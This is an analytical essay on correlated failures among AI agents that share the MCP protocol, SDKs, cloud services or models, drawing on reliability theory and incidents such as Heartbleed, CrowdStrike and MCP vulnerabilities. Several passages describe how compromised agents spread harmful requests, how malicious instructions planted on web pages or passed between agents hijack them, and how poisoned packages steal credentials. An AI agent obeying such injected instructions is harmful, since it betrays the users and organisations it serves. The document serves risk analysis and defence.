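Agents can fail together by the fourth route even if the protocol's text has no weakness and they share no code. Zio (2025) distinguishes common-cause failures, which come directly from one shared cause, from cascading failures, in which the loss of one component puts more load on the rest.

A shared protocol makes it easier for customers to switch suppliers when one fails, which limits the damage if the other suppliers have enough spare capacity but can spread the failure if they don't. Suppose four mills each supply 25 bakeries, and each mill's agent crashes if it receives more than 30 orders in a night. One mill breaks down. If its customers can't quickly switch to another mill, those 25 bakeries go without flour. With a shared protocol, their agents can switch within minutes, but then the other three mills receive about 33 orders each, their agents crash, and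 all 100 bakeries go without. If each mill's agent could have handled 35 orders, all 100 would have got their flour.

Bad instructions can spread in a similar way. Suppose an attacker takes over one agent and makes it send each of its partners a harmful request that complies with the protocol, and each partner has a 5% chance of obeying and passing the request on. If agents have 10 partners each, one compromised agent compromises 0.5 others on average, and the attack reaches about 1 / (1 − 0.5) = 2 agents in total before it dies out. If a common protocol raises the number of partners to 30, each compromised agent compromises 1.5 others on average, and the attack can keep growing until it starts to run out of new agents.

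*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2025) makes the same distinction for AI agents. It lists cascading failures separately from "monoculture collapse", in which agents built on similar models are vulnerable to the same inputs. It covers agents that a single organization controls and leaves agents from different organizations to future work. That case is probably harder, since no one can inspect every agent or switch them all off.

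### How much difference does a common cause make?

Reliability engineers often use a model that K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. It splits each system's probability of failure, *p*, into two parts. A share β comes from a cause that hits every system in the group, and the rest comes from causes that hit one system at a time:

*p* = β*p* + (1 − β)*p*.

If 100 organizations each have a 1% chance of a serious agent failure in a given year, and the failures are independent, an average of one organization fails each year. If β, the share of each organization's failure risk that comes from a common cause, is 0.1, each organization has a 0.9% chance of failing alone, and there is a 0.1% chance of an event that makes all 100 fail. The average is still one failure a year, since β changes only how the failures are grouped. But the chance of 20 or more failures in the same year rises from about 2 ×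 10⁻²⁰ to about 0.001.

Now suppose the organizations converge on one protocol and mostly use the same SDK. More people test and repair it, so each organization's risk falls to 0.2%, but half of the remaining risk comes from shared causes.

| | Independent, 1% risk | Separate systems, 1% risk, β = 0.1 | Converged, 0.2% risk, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average failures per year | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Chance of 20 or more failing | 2 × 10⁻²⁰ | 0.001 | 0.001 |
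| Expected damage, if damage is the square of the number failing | 2 | 12 | 10 |

Convergence cuts the average number of failures to a fifth of what it would be with independent systems. But if damage grows with the square of the number of systems that fail, expected damage rises fivefold, from about 2 to about 10. Nearly all of that damage comes from the one year in a thousand when all 100 systems fail, which contributes 0.001 × 100² = 10.

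In the middle column, where the separate systems would already have a β of 0.1, convergence slightly reduces the expected damage. The chance of a total failure, β*p*, is 0.001 with or without convergence, because convergence raises β fivefold and lowers *p* fivefold. So convergence does much more harm if the separate systems would have been nearly independent than if they would have shared a moderate number of faults anyway.

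The values of β here are assumptions. A checklist in the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 gives values from 0.5% to 10%, according to Rausand and Lundteigen, but the checklist is meant for equipment such as sensors and valves. Agents that use the same SDK share its bugs, so their β could be much higher. If each agent in the converged group has a 0.2% risk of failure, that group does worse than the independent one under squared damage once β is above about 9%.

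Fleming's model also assumes that a common cause hits everyone. In practice, some organizations will have installed an update or turned off the faulty feature. If the common cause occurred twice as often but had only a 50% chance of stopping each organization, each organization's own risk would stay the same, but the expected damage would fall from about 10 to about 5.

### When is it worse to fail together?

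Squaring the number of failures is a crude way to represent the idea that 100 failures at once are more than 100 times as bad as one. This might be true partly because failed agents have to wait for repair. Chen, Kataria and Krishnan (2011), in *Correlated failures, diversification and information security risk*, model failed computers as a queue for repair. Suppose one team can repair one agent a day. If 100 agents fail at widely separated times, each is down for a day, for a total of 100 days. If they all fail on the same morning, the last is down for 100 days and the total is 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050 days. In general, *n* simultaneous failures cause *n*(*n* + 1)/2 days of downtime, which is close to *n*²/2 when *n* is large.

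A shared bug sometimes creates no queue for repairs, because one engineer fixes it and everyone downloads the fix. It might then even be quicker to repair than 100 different bugs. A queue is more likely if each company has to check its own records or reverse its own payments afterward.

Failing together is also worse when the services that fail could otherwise have covered for each other, as bakeries, payment services and pharmacies often can. If each agent instead compiles a weekly sales report, 100 late reports are about 100 times as bad as one, so companies should choose the system with the lowest average risk. In the example above, convergence is better than full independence if damage is proportional to the number of failed agents raised to the power of 1.5, but not if the power is 1.6.

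A company deciding whether to join has little reason to consider the additional damage from simultaneous failures, because much of it falls on other companies and their customers. The company's own risk falls from 1% to 0.2%, so it joins. Similarly, Chen and colleagues argue that companies will buy too much of the same software for their networks if they count the benefits of compatibility but ignore the downtime from correlated failures. However, diversification has its own costs, so it is worthwhile only under certain conditions.

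### Why do separate teams make the same mistakes?

An obvious way to try to reduce β is to have several teams write their own implementations. Engineers have studied this since the late 1970s as *N-version programming*, in which *N* teams write the same program separately, a computer runs all the versions, and the system uses the majority answer. Engineers originally hoped that the versions would fail independently.

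*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) shows why programs written by separate teams usually don't fail independently, even if the teams never communicate. Some inputs are harder to handle than others. Suppose every program handles 99% of messages correctly, but the other 1% are awkward, perhaps because they involve a leap day, and each program has a 50% chance of getting each of those wrong. Each program then fails on about 0.5% of messages. If two programs failed independently, both would fail on 0.5% × 0.5% = 0.0025% of messages. But they both fail on about a quarter of the awkward messages, which is 0.25% of all messages, or 100 times as many.

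More generally, let θ(*x*) be the share of programmers whose program would fail on input *x*. Averaged over the inputs that arrive in use, the chance that two separately written programs both fail is

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The first term on the right is the chance that both programs fail if their failures are independent. The variance of θ measures how much the inputs differ in difficulty, and it is zero only if all inputs are equally hard, which seems very unlikely for any real program. Littlewood and colleagues give an example with five inputs in which one program fails 0.58% of the time and two fail together 0.37% of the time, so adding a second program removes only about a third of the failures.

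Separate programs can still help. If all ten bakeries use the same program, chosen at random, there is a 50% chance that it fails on the leap day and none of them has flour. If each uses a different program, an average of five bakeries go without flour, the same average as with a shared program, but the chance that all ten do is 1 in 1,024, so the town almost certainly has some bread.

Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, reports a test of whether programs written separately from the same specification fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program to examine radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random test cases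 to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 finished programs on a million more cases and compared their answers with those of a heavily tested reference program.

Six of the programs never failed, and all but four were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more failed together in 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if they had failed independently. In two of those tests, eight programs failed. About half of the faults appeared in more than one program, and students at both universities had made each of the shared faults that Knight and Leveson had analyzed.

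Some of these shared mistakes were subtle. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which is mathematically sound but can give the wrong answer after rounding. More than one student, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, forgot that the angle between them could be 180 degrees as well as zero. Knight and Leveson didn't blame the specification, which they had revised to remove its ambiguities after other researchers used an earlier version.

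Supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment, and Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics had misdescribed it. The original paper was fairly modest in its claims. Most of the programmers had less than a year's experience outside their degrees, the longest program had 1,004 lines, and the result might not hold for other problems. Real SDKs also must work with many other programs, which gives developers more chances to make different mistakes. But Eckhardt and Lee's argument doesn't depend on the size of the program or the skill of the programmers, so it would be surprising if SDKs failed independently.

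Littlewood and colleagues report that, in the same experiment, systems in which three of the programs voted were on average ten times as reliable as single programs, although some trios did worse than some single programs. A bakery that runs only one program is no less likely to fail when its neighbors choose different ones, but another bakery is more likely to be open when it fails.

Cost used to be the main obstacle to writing many versions of the same program. Language models have made this much cheaper, and people have started experimenting with it again, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). But ten versions written by the same model may share more mistakes than ten written by different people.

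### Does it help to work differently on purpose?

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to teams that deliberately use different methods, such as different programming languages or ways of testing. Each method has its own pattern of difficulty, θ<sub>A</sub> and θ<sub>B</sub>, and the chance that a program from each fails on the same input becomes

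E[θ<sub>A</sub>] × E[θ<sub>B</sub>] + Cov(θ<sub>A</sub>, θ<sub>B</sub>).

The covariance is positive if both methods tend to fail on the same inputs. It can be negative if each tends to succeed on inputs where the other fails. For example, if programs from method A fail only on dates and programs from method B fail only on currencies, an order with just one of these problems never makes both fail. On such orders, the pair fails together less often than independent programs would.

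Negative covariance is hard to count on. Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation in the data from Knight and Leveson's experiment and a negative one in another experiment, in which researchers had planted errors. Littlewood and colleagues call the second case rather contrived. They also point out that a method chosen for being different may be worse, and that two programs from the best method can then be safer than one from each method.

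Airbus used different software versions in the flight controls of its A320 family, but Boeing decided against doing so for the 777. Keeping the versions separate would have required Boeing to restrict communication between its software engineers and system engineers, which helps them catch errors in the requirements. Trying to avoid common mistakes in the code could therefore have let through more mistakes in the requirements, which would have affected every version.

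Open protocols have a milder form of the same problem. Maintainers of different SDKs can discuss the specification in public, which helps them find its ambiguities but may also spread one team's misreading to the others. Separate implementations also help here, because when two of them interpret a message differently, someone has to work out whether the specification is unclear.

### The dispute over Windows

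A *monoculture* is a population of systems that rely on the same component and so share its weaknesses. The word comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a field of identical plants. It became popular in computer security after *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) argued that the dominance of Microsoft's products was a security risk. In *Monoculture on the Potomac* (2003), the technology journalist Jon Udell agreed with that thesis but found both the report and the news coverage "strangely unsatisfactory".

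Geer restated the argument in *Monoculture* (Geer and Aucsmith, 2003). A computer that has been successfully attacked becomes an attacker itself, and the attack spreads most easily when the next computer is identical. Owners of a unique system, such as an airport's radar, can protect it with backups and several layers of defense. Geer thought the only answer for millions of identical, flawed computers was to use different platforms.

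Dave Aucsmith replied in the same article that companies standardize for good reasons. Using several platforms makes computers more expensive to buy and maintain, and companies that write their own applications would have to rewrite them for each platform. Airlines don't buy as many types of aircraft as possible to guard against a design defect grounding one of them.

The airline comparison works for a single company but not for a whole industry. If one airline has to ground its fleet, passengers can fly with another. If every airline flew the same aircraft and it had to be grounded, passengers would have no alternative. Geer was mainly worried about the country, while Aucsmith was describing a company's choice, so both could be right.

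Critics of diversity also make two arguments about security itself. The first is that diversity divides the work of defense. Twenty experts reviewing one SDK will probably find more of its bugs than two experts would find in each of ten SDKs, which is a reason to expect convergence to lower individual risk. Less popular SDKs may also stay weak for longer, as the gaps in MCP's official PHP library suggest.

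The other argument is that each additional system gives an attacker another point of entry. Suppose a company runs two different platforms, each with a 1% chance of an exploitable hole, and breaking into either one exposes the same customer records. The company's risk nearly doubles, to about 2%. But if half the companies in a market use one platform and half use the other, a hole in either platform exposes only half the companies. Diversity between companies can therefore limit a disaster even when diversity within a company makes that company more vulnerable.

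Microsoft later adopted some diversity. In March 2006 it announced that Windows Vista would scramble its code to make attacks by viruses and worms harder, according to CIO Insight's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006), and Geer felt vindicated. The change arguably also supported Aucsmith's argument that computer systems should have standard interfaces with varied defenses behind them. Vista's users could keep running the same applications, while attackers could rely less on every copy being identical.

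Protocols are well suited to this compromise because they standardize the messages but let each company choose its own code. In the trade-off that Chen and colleagues describe, companies that diversify their software lose the compatibility that comes from running the same software as others. A company that chooses an unusual but well-tested implementation of MCP gives up much less, because it can in principle still reach every MCP server. It is still exposed to flaws in the specification, the loss of shared services, and whatever its partners' agents send it.

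## What common failures have already occurred?

Many AI agents have had the same security flaw at the same time, but there are few documented cases in which many of them failed together. *Shared exposure*, in which many systems have the same weakness, does not always lead to *simultaneous harm*, in which many of them stop, leak data or lose money together. For example, a flaw can remain in half a million websites for two years with no known damage. Simultaneous harm can also happen quickly, since a bad update can crash 8.5 million computers in an hour and a half.

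Older internet failures include examples of both, by each of the four routes through which a fault can reach many systems.

| Case | What the systems shared | Exposure | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTTP/2 Rapid Reset, 2023 | Specification | Many unrelated web servers | Record attacks, mostly absorbed |
| KeyTrap, 2024 | Specification | About 31% of web users, through their address lookups | None known |
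| Heartbleed, 2014 | Implementation | About 500,000 secure websites | Some thefts of data |
| Local programs in MCP's SDKs, 2026 | Implementation | Up to 200,000 installations, by OX Security's estimate | Only OX's own tests |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Service | Windows computers running its software | 8.5 million crashed |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | Service | About a fifth of websites | Errors on many sites for about three hours |
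| Routing experiment, 2010 | Connections | Networks next to certain Cisco routers | About 1% of routes became unstable |

### Faults in a specification

HTTP/2, a version of the protocol browsers use to fetch web pages, lets a browser cancel a request that the server may already have started working on. In August 2023, attackers began using this feature to overload servers. Google faced a peak of 398 million requests per second, more than seven times its previous record, and Cloudflare traced the attack on its own network to only about 20,000 computers. Products with no code in common had the same weakness, including Apache Tomcat, Microsoft's web server and the standard library of the Go programming language.

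No single patch could fix every affected program, so each supplier had to change its own after Google, Cloudflare and Amazon announced the problem together in October. HAProxy, which distributes traffic among servers, was not affected because its developers had dealt with a similar problem in 2018. A careful implementation can therefore sometimes avoid a weakness that the specification makes likely.

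KeyTrap was harder to avoid because the flaw was in a shared standard. The Domain Name System (DNS) turns website names into numerical addresses, and DNSSEC adds signatures that show whether the answers are genuine. The DNSSEC standard required resolvers, the programs that look up addresses, to keep trying combinations of keys and signatures until one worked. Researchers at ATHENE, a German security center, found that a single malicious answer could keep some resolvers busy for up to 16 hours. Every major resolver followed the rule, so switching suppliers would not have helped.

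The suppliers prepared their patches in secret and released them in February 2024. Each patch limits how many combinations a resolver will try, so in a sense the suppliers agreed to break the rule. There is no sign that anyone used KeyTrap in an attack before the release.

MCP's specification has also had weaknesses. The July 2026 version removed some of them, including server-initiated prompts, and made a recent version of OAuth mandatory, according to SC Media's *Model Context Protocol overhaul introduces new security challenges for developers* (2026). But researchers at Akamai, an internet infrastructure company, warned that the same version creates new risks. For example, the client now holds information that servers used to keep, and an attacker might alter it. The fixes also protect only the systems that adopt the new version.

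### Faults in shared code

Heartbleed is the clearest case of a fault in an implementation. OpenSSL is a free library that many websites use to encrypt their connections. A feature added in 2012 did not check whether a message's stated length matched its actual length, so a server could reply with pieces of its own memory, possibly including passwords. When researchers disclosed the flaw in April 2014, the survey company Netcraft counted about half a million secure websites at risk. The encryption standard was sound, and Microsoft's web server, which used different code, was unaffected.

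OpenSSL published a fix the same day. Two days later, only about 11% of the most popular secure websites were still vulnerable. But updating the library didn't protect sites whose keys had already leaked. Only about a tenth of the vulnerable sites replaced their security certificates within a month, and about one in seven of those kept the same private key, which left them exposed if that key had leaked. Attackers used the flaw to steal about 900 people's social insurance numbers from Canada's tax agency, but there was no mass failure.

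Agents have had similar flaws on a smaller scale. A flaw in MCP's official Python SDK could let a malicious server steal the credentials an agent uses to sign in, according to The Hacker News' *Official MCP Python SDK Flaw Can Let Malicious Servers Steal OAuth Credentials* (2026). Developers had to update to version 1.30.0 or 2.2.0 to get the maintainers' fix. A flaw in the connector mcp-remote could let an attacker run commands on a user's computer. Developers had downloaded the connector nearly half a million times, according to the security company CloudSEK. Techzine reported that version 0.1.16 fixed the flaw.

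### The dispute over how MCP starts local programs

The biggest claim about shared agent code came in April 2026 from OX Security, a company that sells tools for finding software flaws. It concerns MCP servers that run on the same computer as the agent. The host application stores the command that starts such a server in a configuration, and the SDK runs whatever command it finds there. This is fine if the computer's owner wrote the configuration. But if an application lets strangers change it, they can run their own commands, which is called command injection.

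OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* reports that the behavior exists in all of MCP's official SDKs. OX found more than 7,000 publicly accessible servers and estimated up to 200,000 vulnerable installations in total. It successfully ran commands on six live platforms. It also reported at least ten vulnerabilities that received numbers in CVE, the public catalog of security flaws. OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* lists 12 of these, plus five that other researchers reported separately.

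The ten or more vulnerabilities are much better evidence than the 150 million downloads. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report* splits the downloads into 73 million for the official Python SDK, 57 million for LiteLLM and 22 million for FastMCP. FastMCP uses the Python SDK, so installing it can add to both counts.

The estimate of 200,000 is uncertain too. *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* explains that OX extrapolated it from the 7,000 public servers. A study reported in Forkast's *The Model Context Protocol Reaches a Security Inflection Point* (2026) later found just over 21,000 MCP servers on the public internet. If OX's upper estimate is right, most of the vulnerable installations must be on private networks or personal computers, which strangers usually find harder to reach.

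OX asked Anthropic to change the SDKs, but Anthropic declined, calling the behavior expected and leaving developers responsible for checking inputs. Anthropic replied, "we believe that this design does represent a secure default," according to flyingpenguin. The makers of LangChain, a popular framework for building agents, also held application developers responsible. OX's advisory lists Amazon, NVIDIA and the maintainers of FastMCP among others that treated the behavior as expected.

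There is a good argument for Anthropic's position, since a feature for starting programs has to start programs. Patch Day Alert's *Anthropic's MCP gives every downstream app unauthenticated RCE* reports that the security company ARMO argued this feature was no more dangerous than installing an ordinary software package. Smimite, in *The 'mother of all AI supply chains' advisory*, also thought that OX's technical finding was narrower than its headline. The harm occurs only if an application makes the mistake of passing an outsider's input to the SDK.

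However, developers of at least 12 products made that mistake. A safer default in the SDKs could have protected many of them at once. Without one, each developer had to find its own solution. When OX published its table of ten affected products, three had patches, one had an added warning, and the other six were listed only as reported.

As a fix, OX suggested that the SDKs run only commands on an approved list, but it had already found ways around such lists in two products. OX also had a commercial reason to make the flaw sound important, since it used the announcement to promote new product features that detect the flaw. That doesn't cast doubt on the individual vulnerabilities, several of which suppliers fixed.

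This case falls between a specification fault and an implementation fault. Under MCP's specification, the client starts local servers, so a separately written SDK would have to do so too. But its developers could add restrictions that the official SDKs lack.

### When everyone uses the same supplier

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to computers that ran its software, and about 8.5 million Windows machines crashed. Airlines canceled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed appointments. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed computers couldn't download the correction, so people had to repair them by hand. As in the earlier example of 100 failed agents, the machines waited in a queue for repair, and it took about ten days to bring almost all of them back.

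The affected companies failed at the same time because they shared CrowdStrike's delivery service as well as its code. CrowdStrike installed its faulty file on their computers in one morning, whereas website owners had installed the version of OpenSSL with the Heartbleed bug at different times over two years.

The cloud outages of late 2025 had a similar cause. On October 20, a fault in Amazon's address-management software left a database service in Virginia without a working address. Other Amazon services that depended on the database also failed, so the outage was partly a cascade. Full recovery took about 15 hours. Nine days later, a faulty configuration change disrupted Microsoft's cloud for about eight hours.

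The Cloudflare outage on November 18 is more relevant to agents. Cloudflare uses a regularly updated file to distinguish bots from people. That day the file grew too large for the program that read it, and Cloudflare sent the file to its whole network. Many people couldn't reach ChatGPT or Claude, even though OpenAI and Anthropic are competitors with separate models. No agent protocol was involved, and a second protocol would not have helped if its traffic also went through Cloudflare.

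Agents also depend on tool servers that other companies run. In 2025 the software company Asana discovered that its MCP server could show one customer's data to another. Glama's *Index of Reported MCP-Based Security Vulnerabilities* lists about 1,000 affected customers and 34 days of exposure, with no reports that anyone exploited the flaw. Because the service was shared, Asana could fix the flaw for every customer in one place, but it took the server offline for nearly two weeks to do so. The outage is one of the better-documented cases of many companies' agents losing a tool at once.

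An attacker can also poison a package that developers download. In September 2025, researchers found that a package called postmark-mcp was secretly copying its users' emails to an outsider. CloudSEK describes it as the first confirmed malicious MCP server in real use. In March 2026, attackers published two poisoned versions of LiteLLM, a library that lets one program use models from many companies. Both versions stole credentials from the computers that installed them. One of the developers who discovered the attack had not chosen to install LiteLLM. An MCP tool had installed it as a dependency.

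The Python Package Index, which distributes LiteLLM, blocked the poisoned versions within hours. Nobody seems to have published how many agents the attack stopped, and its purpose was theft, which works better if the agents keep running. Registries could spread a malicious package further. In tests, OX got its own submission into nine of 11 MCP registries, so an attacker might be able to do the same.

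### A message that made healthy routers fail

Networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to tell each other which internet addresses they can reach. In August 2010, researchers at Duke University and RIPE NCC, which manages internet addresses in Europe, sent an unusual but valid experimental BGP message. Some Cisco routers corrupted the message and passed it on, but kept working. Their neighbors recognized that the message was malformed and closed the connection, as the standard required. When they reconnected, they could receive the same message again.

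More than 3,500 blocks of addresses, about 1% of the total, became unstable. The researchers stopped the experiment within half an hour, and Cisco issued a fix. The bug was in Cisco's routers, but the connections failed because neighboring routers followed the rules. Testing each product alone could easily have missed this, since one product created the bad message and another reacted to it.

In 2015 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many internet standards, changed the rule so that routers should discard the faulty route in most such cases and keep the connection open. But in May 2025, some Arista routers still dropped their connections when they received a malformed message that Juniper routers had forwarded.

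Most evidence so far of attacks spreading between agents comes from researchers. *Le Model Context Protocol (MCP), utilisé pour les communications entre agents IA* describes a demonstration in which malicious instructions passed from one agent to another because agents trusted others inside the same organization by default. *Protocol Pivoting* (2026) describes three plausible but hypothetical scenarios in which an attacker gets in through one protocol and moves to another. For instance, a compromised agent that uses MCP could pass a task to a second agent over A2A, and the second agent might trust it.

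### Did MCP's design cause the same flaw five times?

In October 2026, Stanciuc reported in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* that five organizations had fixed the same type of flaw in their MCP servers. They were Google, JPMorgan, the database company Weaviate, the French government's digital directorate and the Indonesian city of Tangerang. An independent researcher, Syed Anas Mohiuddin, had reported all five flaws.

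The flaw is server-side request forgery (SSRF), in which a server fetches a web address supplied by someone else without properly checking where the address leads. An outsider may then be able to make the server contact private systems that only it can reach. With an MCP server, the address comes from an agent, which may have read it on a hostile web page.

Mohiuddin argues that the way MCP works invites this mistake. In May he predicted that, if he was right, teams that shared no code or owner would keep making it. *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026), a draft he submitted to the IETF a month later, argues that servers trust their inputs even though an attacker can influence the language model that produces them. He also states in the draft that MCP has no binding security requirements, which is too strong now that the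 July version of MCP makes OAuth mandatory. But OAuth controls who may call a tool and doesn't check which addresses the tool fetches.

Others see an ordinary web mistake in a new place. Elusive Thoughts (2026), a security blog, recommends assessing MCP servers against the standard list of web vulnerabilities. Akamai found flaws in three other MCP servers, including missing authentication and unsafe database queries, which it described as common types. Similar mistakes appear outside MCP. *Laravel AI SDK and Laravel MCP Security Fixes* (Barnes, 2026) reports that in September the developers of Laravel, a web framework, fixed an SSRF flaw in parts of its AI library that connect to two other systems. They fixed a different flaw in Laravel's MCP package on the same day.

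Mohiuddin's prediction came true, but we would expect that under either explanation. SSRF was already common enough in 2021 to appear in a well-known list of the ten most serious web security risks. Knight and Leveson's students also made the same mistakes without sharing code or using an agent protocol.

Details of two of the cases count somewhat against a structural explanation. JPMorgan's server had two tools that fetched content, but only one checked addresses against an approved list. The code came from an Amazon project that had never fetched addresses supplied by callers. So developers could avoid the flaw while using MCP, and some did. The flaw in Google's program was subtler. The program checked some of its input but didn't properly control redirects from one address to another, according to *CVE-2026-14540 Detail*, an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database.

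### How common is the flaw?

It's also hard to interpret five cases without knowing how many servers Mohiuddin tested. Two surveys give very different rates of SSRF vulnerability. CloudSEK cites an analysis by the company BlueRock that found 36.7% of more than 7,000 MCP servers vulnerable. At that rate, a researcher would need to test about 14 servers to find five with the flaw.

In the other survey, *ToFu*, which also appeared in October, Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues (2026) sent hostile inputs to tools on 273 open-source MCP servers and verified the results by hand. They found 253 bugs, affecting 118 of the servers (43%), but only seven of the bugs were SSRF. Even if each of those seven was on a different server, only 2.6% of the servers had one. At that rate, a researcher would have to test almost 200 servers to find five with an SSRF bug.

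The truth is probably somewhere in between. Automated scans can flag code that an attacker couldn't exploit, and more than 100 of the 508 problems that Ananto and colleagues' program initially reported turned out not to be vulnerabilities. But the program also missed some real ones, including five SSRF bugs on a single WordPress server that the researchers found only when they turned on every available check. The program tested most tools for only a minute and couldn't fully test servers that needed a password or an outside account.

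In 173 of the 253 bugs, the server either returned hostile text without making it safe or let it into a log. These are usually less serious than the 64 that gave access to files outside the permitted folder. Ananto and colleagues chose popular projects that they could run on their own computers, so the servers weren't a random sample. The survey is good evidence that many MCP tools handle hostile input badly, but it can't show that MCP is the reason because it had no comparison group.

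### What comparison would settle it?

A fair test would compare three groups of programs that fetch web addresses: MCP tools, tools that agents use without MCP, and ordinary web services with no agents involved. Researchers would match the programs for age, popularity, programming language and team size, then test them all the same way.

If MCP tools had the flaw much more often than the other two groups, Mohiuddin's explanation would look strong. If both kinds of agent tool had similarly high rates, the likely cause would be developers trusting language models, and changing protocols wouldn't help. Equal rates in all three groups would point to an ordinary web mistake. The researchers would need about 200 programs in each group to reliably distinguish a rate of 10% from one of 20%.

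Existing studies can't substitute for this. *ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 open-source agent applications and found 365 vulnerabilities in 19 of them, according to *ChainFuzzer and the Multi-Tool Kill Chain* (2026). But 302 of these involved several tools working together, while Ananto and colleagues tested one tool at a time, so the two studies' rates measure different things.

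The ordinary explanation seems more likely for most of these flaws. MCP could still make them more dangerous without making them more common. An attacker usually has to send a request to exploit an ordinary web service, but may be able to exploit an agent's tool just by leaving instructions on a page the agent will read. The comparison should therefore also measure how often an outsider can reach the flaw.

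### Exposure and harm among agents

Many agents already share exposure to security flaws. CloudSEK reports that researchers filed more than 30 numbered vulnerabilities in MCP servers, clients and related systems in January and February 2026. More have followed, including a server-side request forgery (SSRF) flaw in mcp-fetch-server. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-141591* (2026) listed it on December 2 with a severity score of 9.2 out of 10 and no known exploitation.

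There is much less evidence of simultaneous harm. Cloud outages have made competing assistants unavailable at the same time, and Asana's customers lost access to the same tool for nearly two weeks. The poisoned packages stole data from some of the people who installed them. But there seems to be no public record of a flaw in MCP's specification or official SDKs making many companies' agents fail at once.

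That is mildly reassuring at best. Thefts can go unnoticed. Those that exploited Heartbleed often did, because the attack left no trace in ordinary logs. Many companies also have no duty to publish their agents' failures. MCP is only two years old, and if mass failures happened at random at a rate of 1.5 a year, there would be a 5% chance of seeing none in two years. For much of that time, far fewer companies relied on agents than do now.

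## How much correlated failure comes from shared models instead?

Agents that use different protocols can still make the same mistake if they run on the same language model or on models that tend to err alike. In tests, models from competing companies often make strongly correlated errors, so switching to another supplier's model may give a company less independence than it expects. But most of these tests use exam questions, forecasts or simulations. They don't show what share of real agents' failures comes from shared models.

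A shared model can also do harm on an ordinary day, when nothing has broken.

### Two bakeries and one algorithm

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that two firms can each have good reason to adopt a better algorithm and both end up worse off. In its model, the firms rank the same job candidates, each using either its own judgment or an algorithm available to both. They then hire in random order, and each takes its highest-ranked remaining candidate.

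Suppose two bakeries each need one baker, and the three candidates are worth 10, 2 and 0 to whoever hires them. A ranking either gets the order right or makes one mistake, which is to put the best candidate last. Each bakery's own ranking is right 60% of the time, and the two bakeries err independently. The algorithm is right 80% of the time but gives both bakeries the same ranking. On average, a bakery hires a baker worth:

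| | Rival uses its own ranking | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Uses its own ranking | 5.2 | 4.8 |
| Uses the algorithm | 6.4 | 5.0 |

A bakery does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does. So both adopt it and get 5 each, although they would get 5.2 each if both used their own rankings. The shared algorithm is wrong 20% of the time, and then both bakeries miss the best baker. With separate rankings, they both miss her only if both rankings are wrong, which happens 40% × 40% = 16% of the time.

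The bakeries fall into this trap only if the algorithm is right between about 77% and 84% of the time. Above that range, sharing the algorithm beats using separate rankings. Below it, a bakery whose rival uses the algorithm should keep its own ranking.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that under two conditions, however accurate two firms' own rankings are, there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm does better to adopt whatever the other does, even though they would hire better candidates overall if both used their own rankings. The first condition is that when two equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's first choice is better on average than its second. The second is that the firm that hires second does better when the first firm used a less accurate ranking. Several standard models of ranking errors meet both conditions, but in one well-known model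 sharing a ranking makes no difference.

The losses seem to be small. Kleinberg and Raghavan give one example with a loss of about 4% and another, with three firms, in which each firm's average result falls from 0.552 to 0.551. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives an upper limit on the loss in a similar hiring market and concludes that the risk there doesn't seem grave. Firms can also adapt. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) finds that they do much better when they account for their rivals' behavior than when they all interview the algorithm's favorites.

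### Do shared parts make systems fail the same people?

Most companies' AI systems have only some parts in common. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) proposes the *component-sharing hypothesis*, that systems with the same training data or underlying model will tend to fail the same people. The paper measures this overlap by dividing the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the failures were independent. With independent errors, two lenders that each wrongly reject 10% of applicants would both wrongly reject 1% of them. If both wrongly reject 4%, the ratio is 4.

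Bommasani and colleagues tested the effect of shared data by training groups of models on German credit records and US census records. In some groups, all the models learned from the same records, while in others each learned from a separate sample of the same source. Models that shared records generally failed more of the same people. Average accuracy was nearly identical in both cases, so checking accuracy alone would not have revealed the difference.

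Sharing a model gave mixed results. With text, systems that kept the shared model unchanged had the most overlap in their failures, as the hypothesis predicts. With photographs, systems trained from scratch overlapped more than systems built on a shared model. Bommasani and colleagues suspect that the shared model's much larger training set kept it from learning the quirks of a small collection of celebrity photographs. If so, sharing a model can sometimes reduce correlated failure by keeping systems from all learning the quirks of the same small dataset.

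According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026), training several models on the same data can help prevent shared mistakes if those mistakes come from random choices during training, since another run may choose differently. But if the data contains nobody from a certain group, every model may make the same mistakes about that group. A random sample of 100 records has a 37% chance of missing a group that makes up 1% of the population, and it takes about 460 records to cut that chance to 1%.

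### How often do language models make the same mistake?

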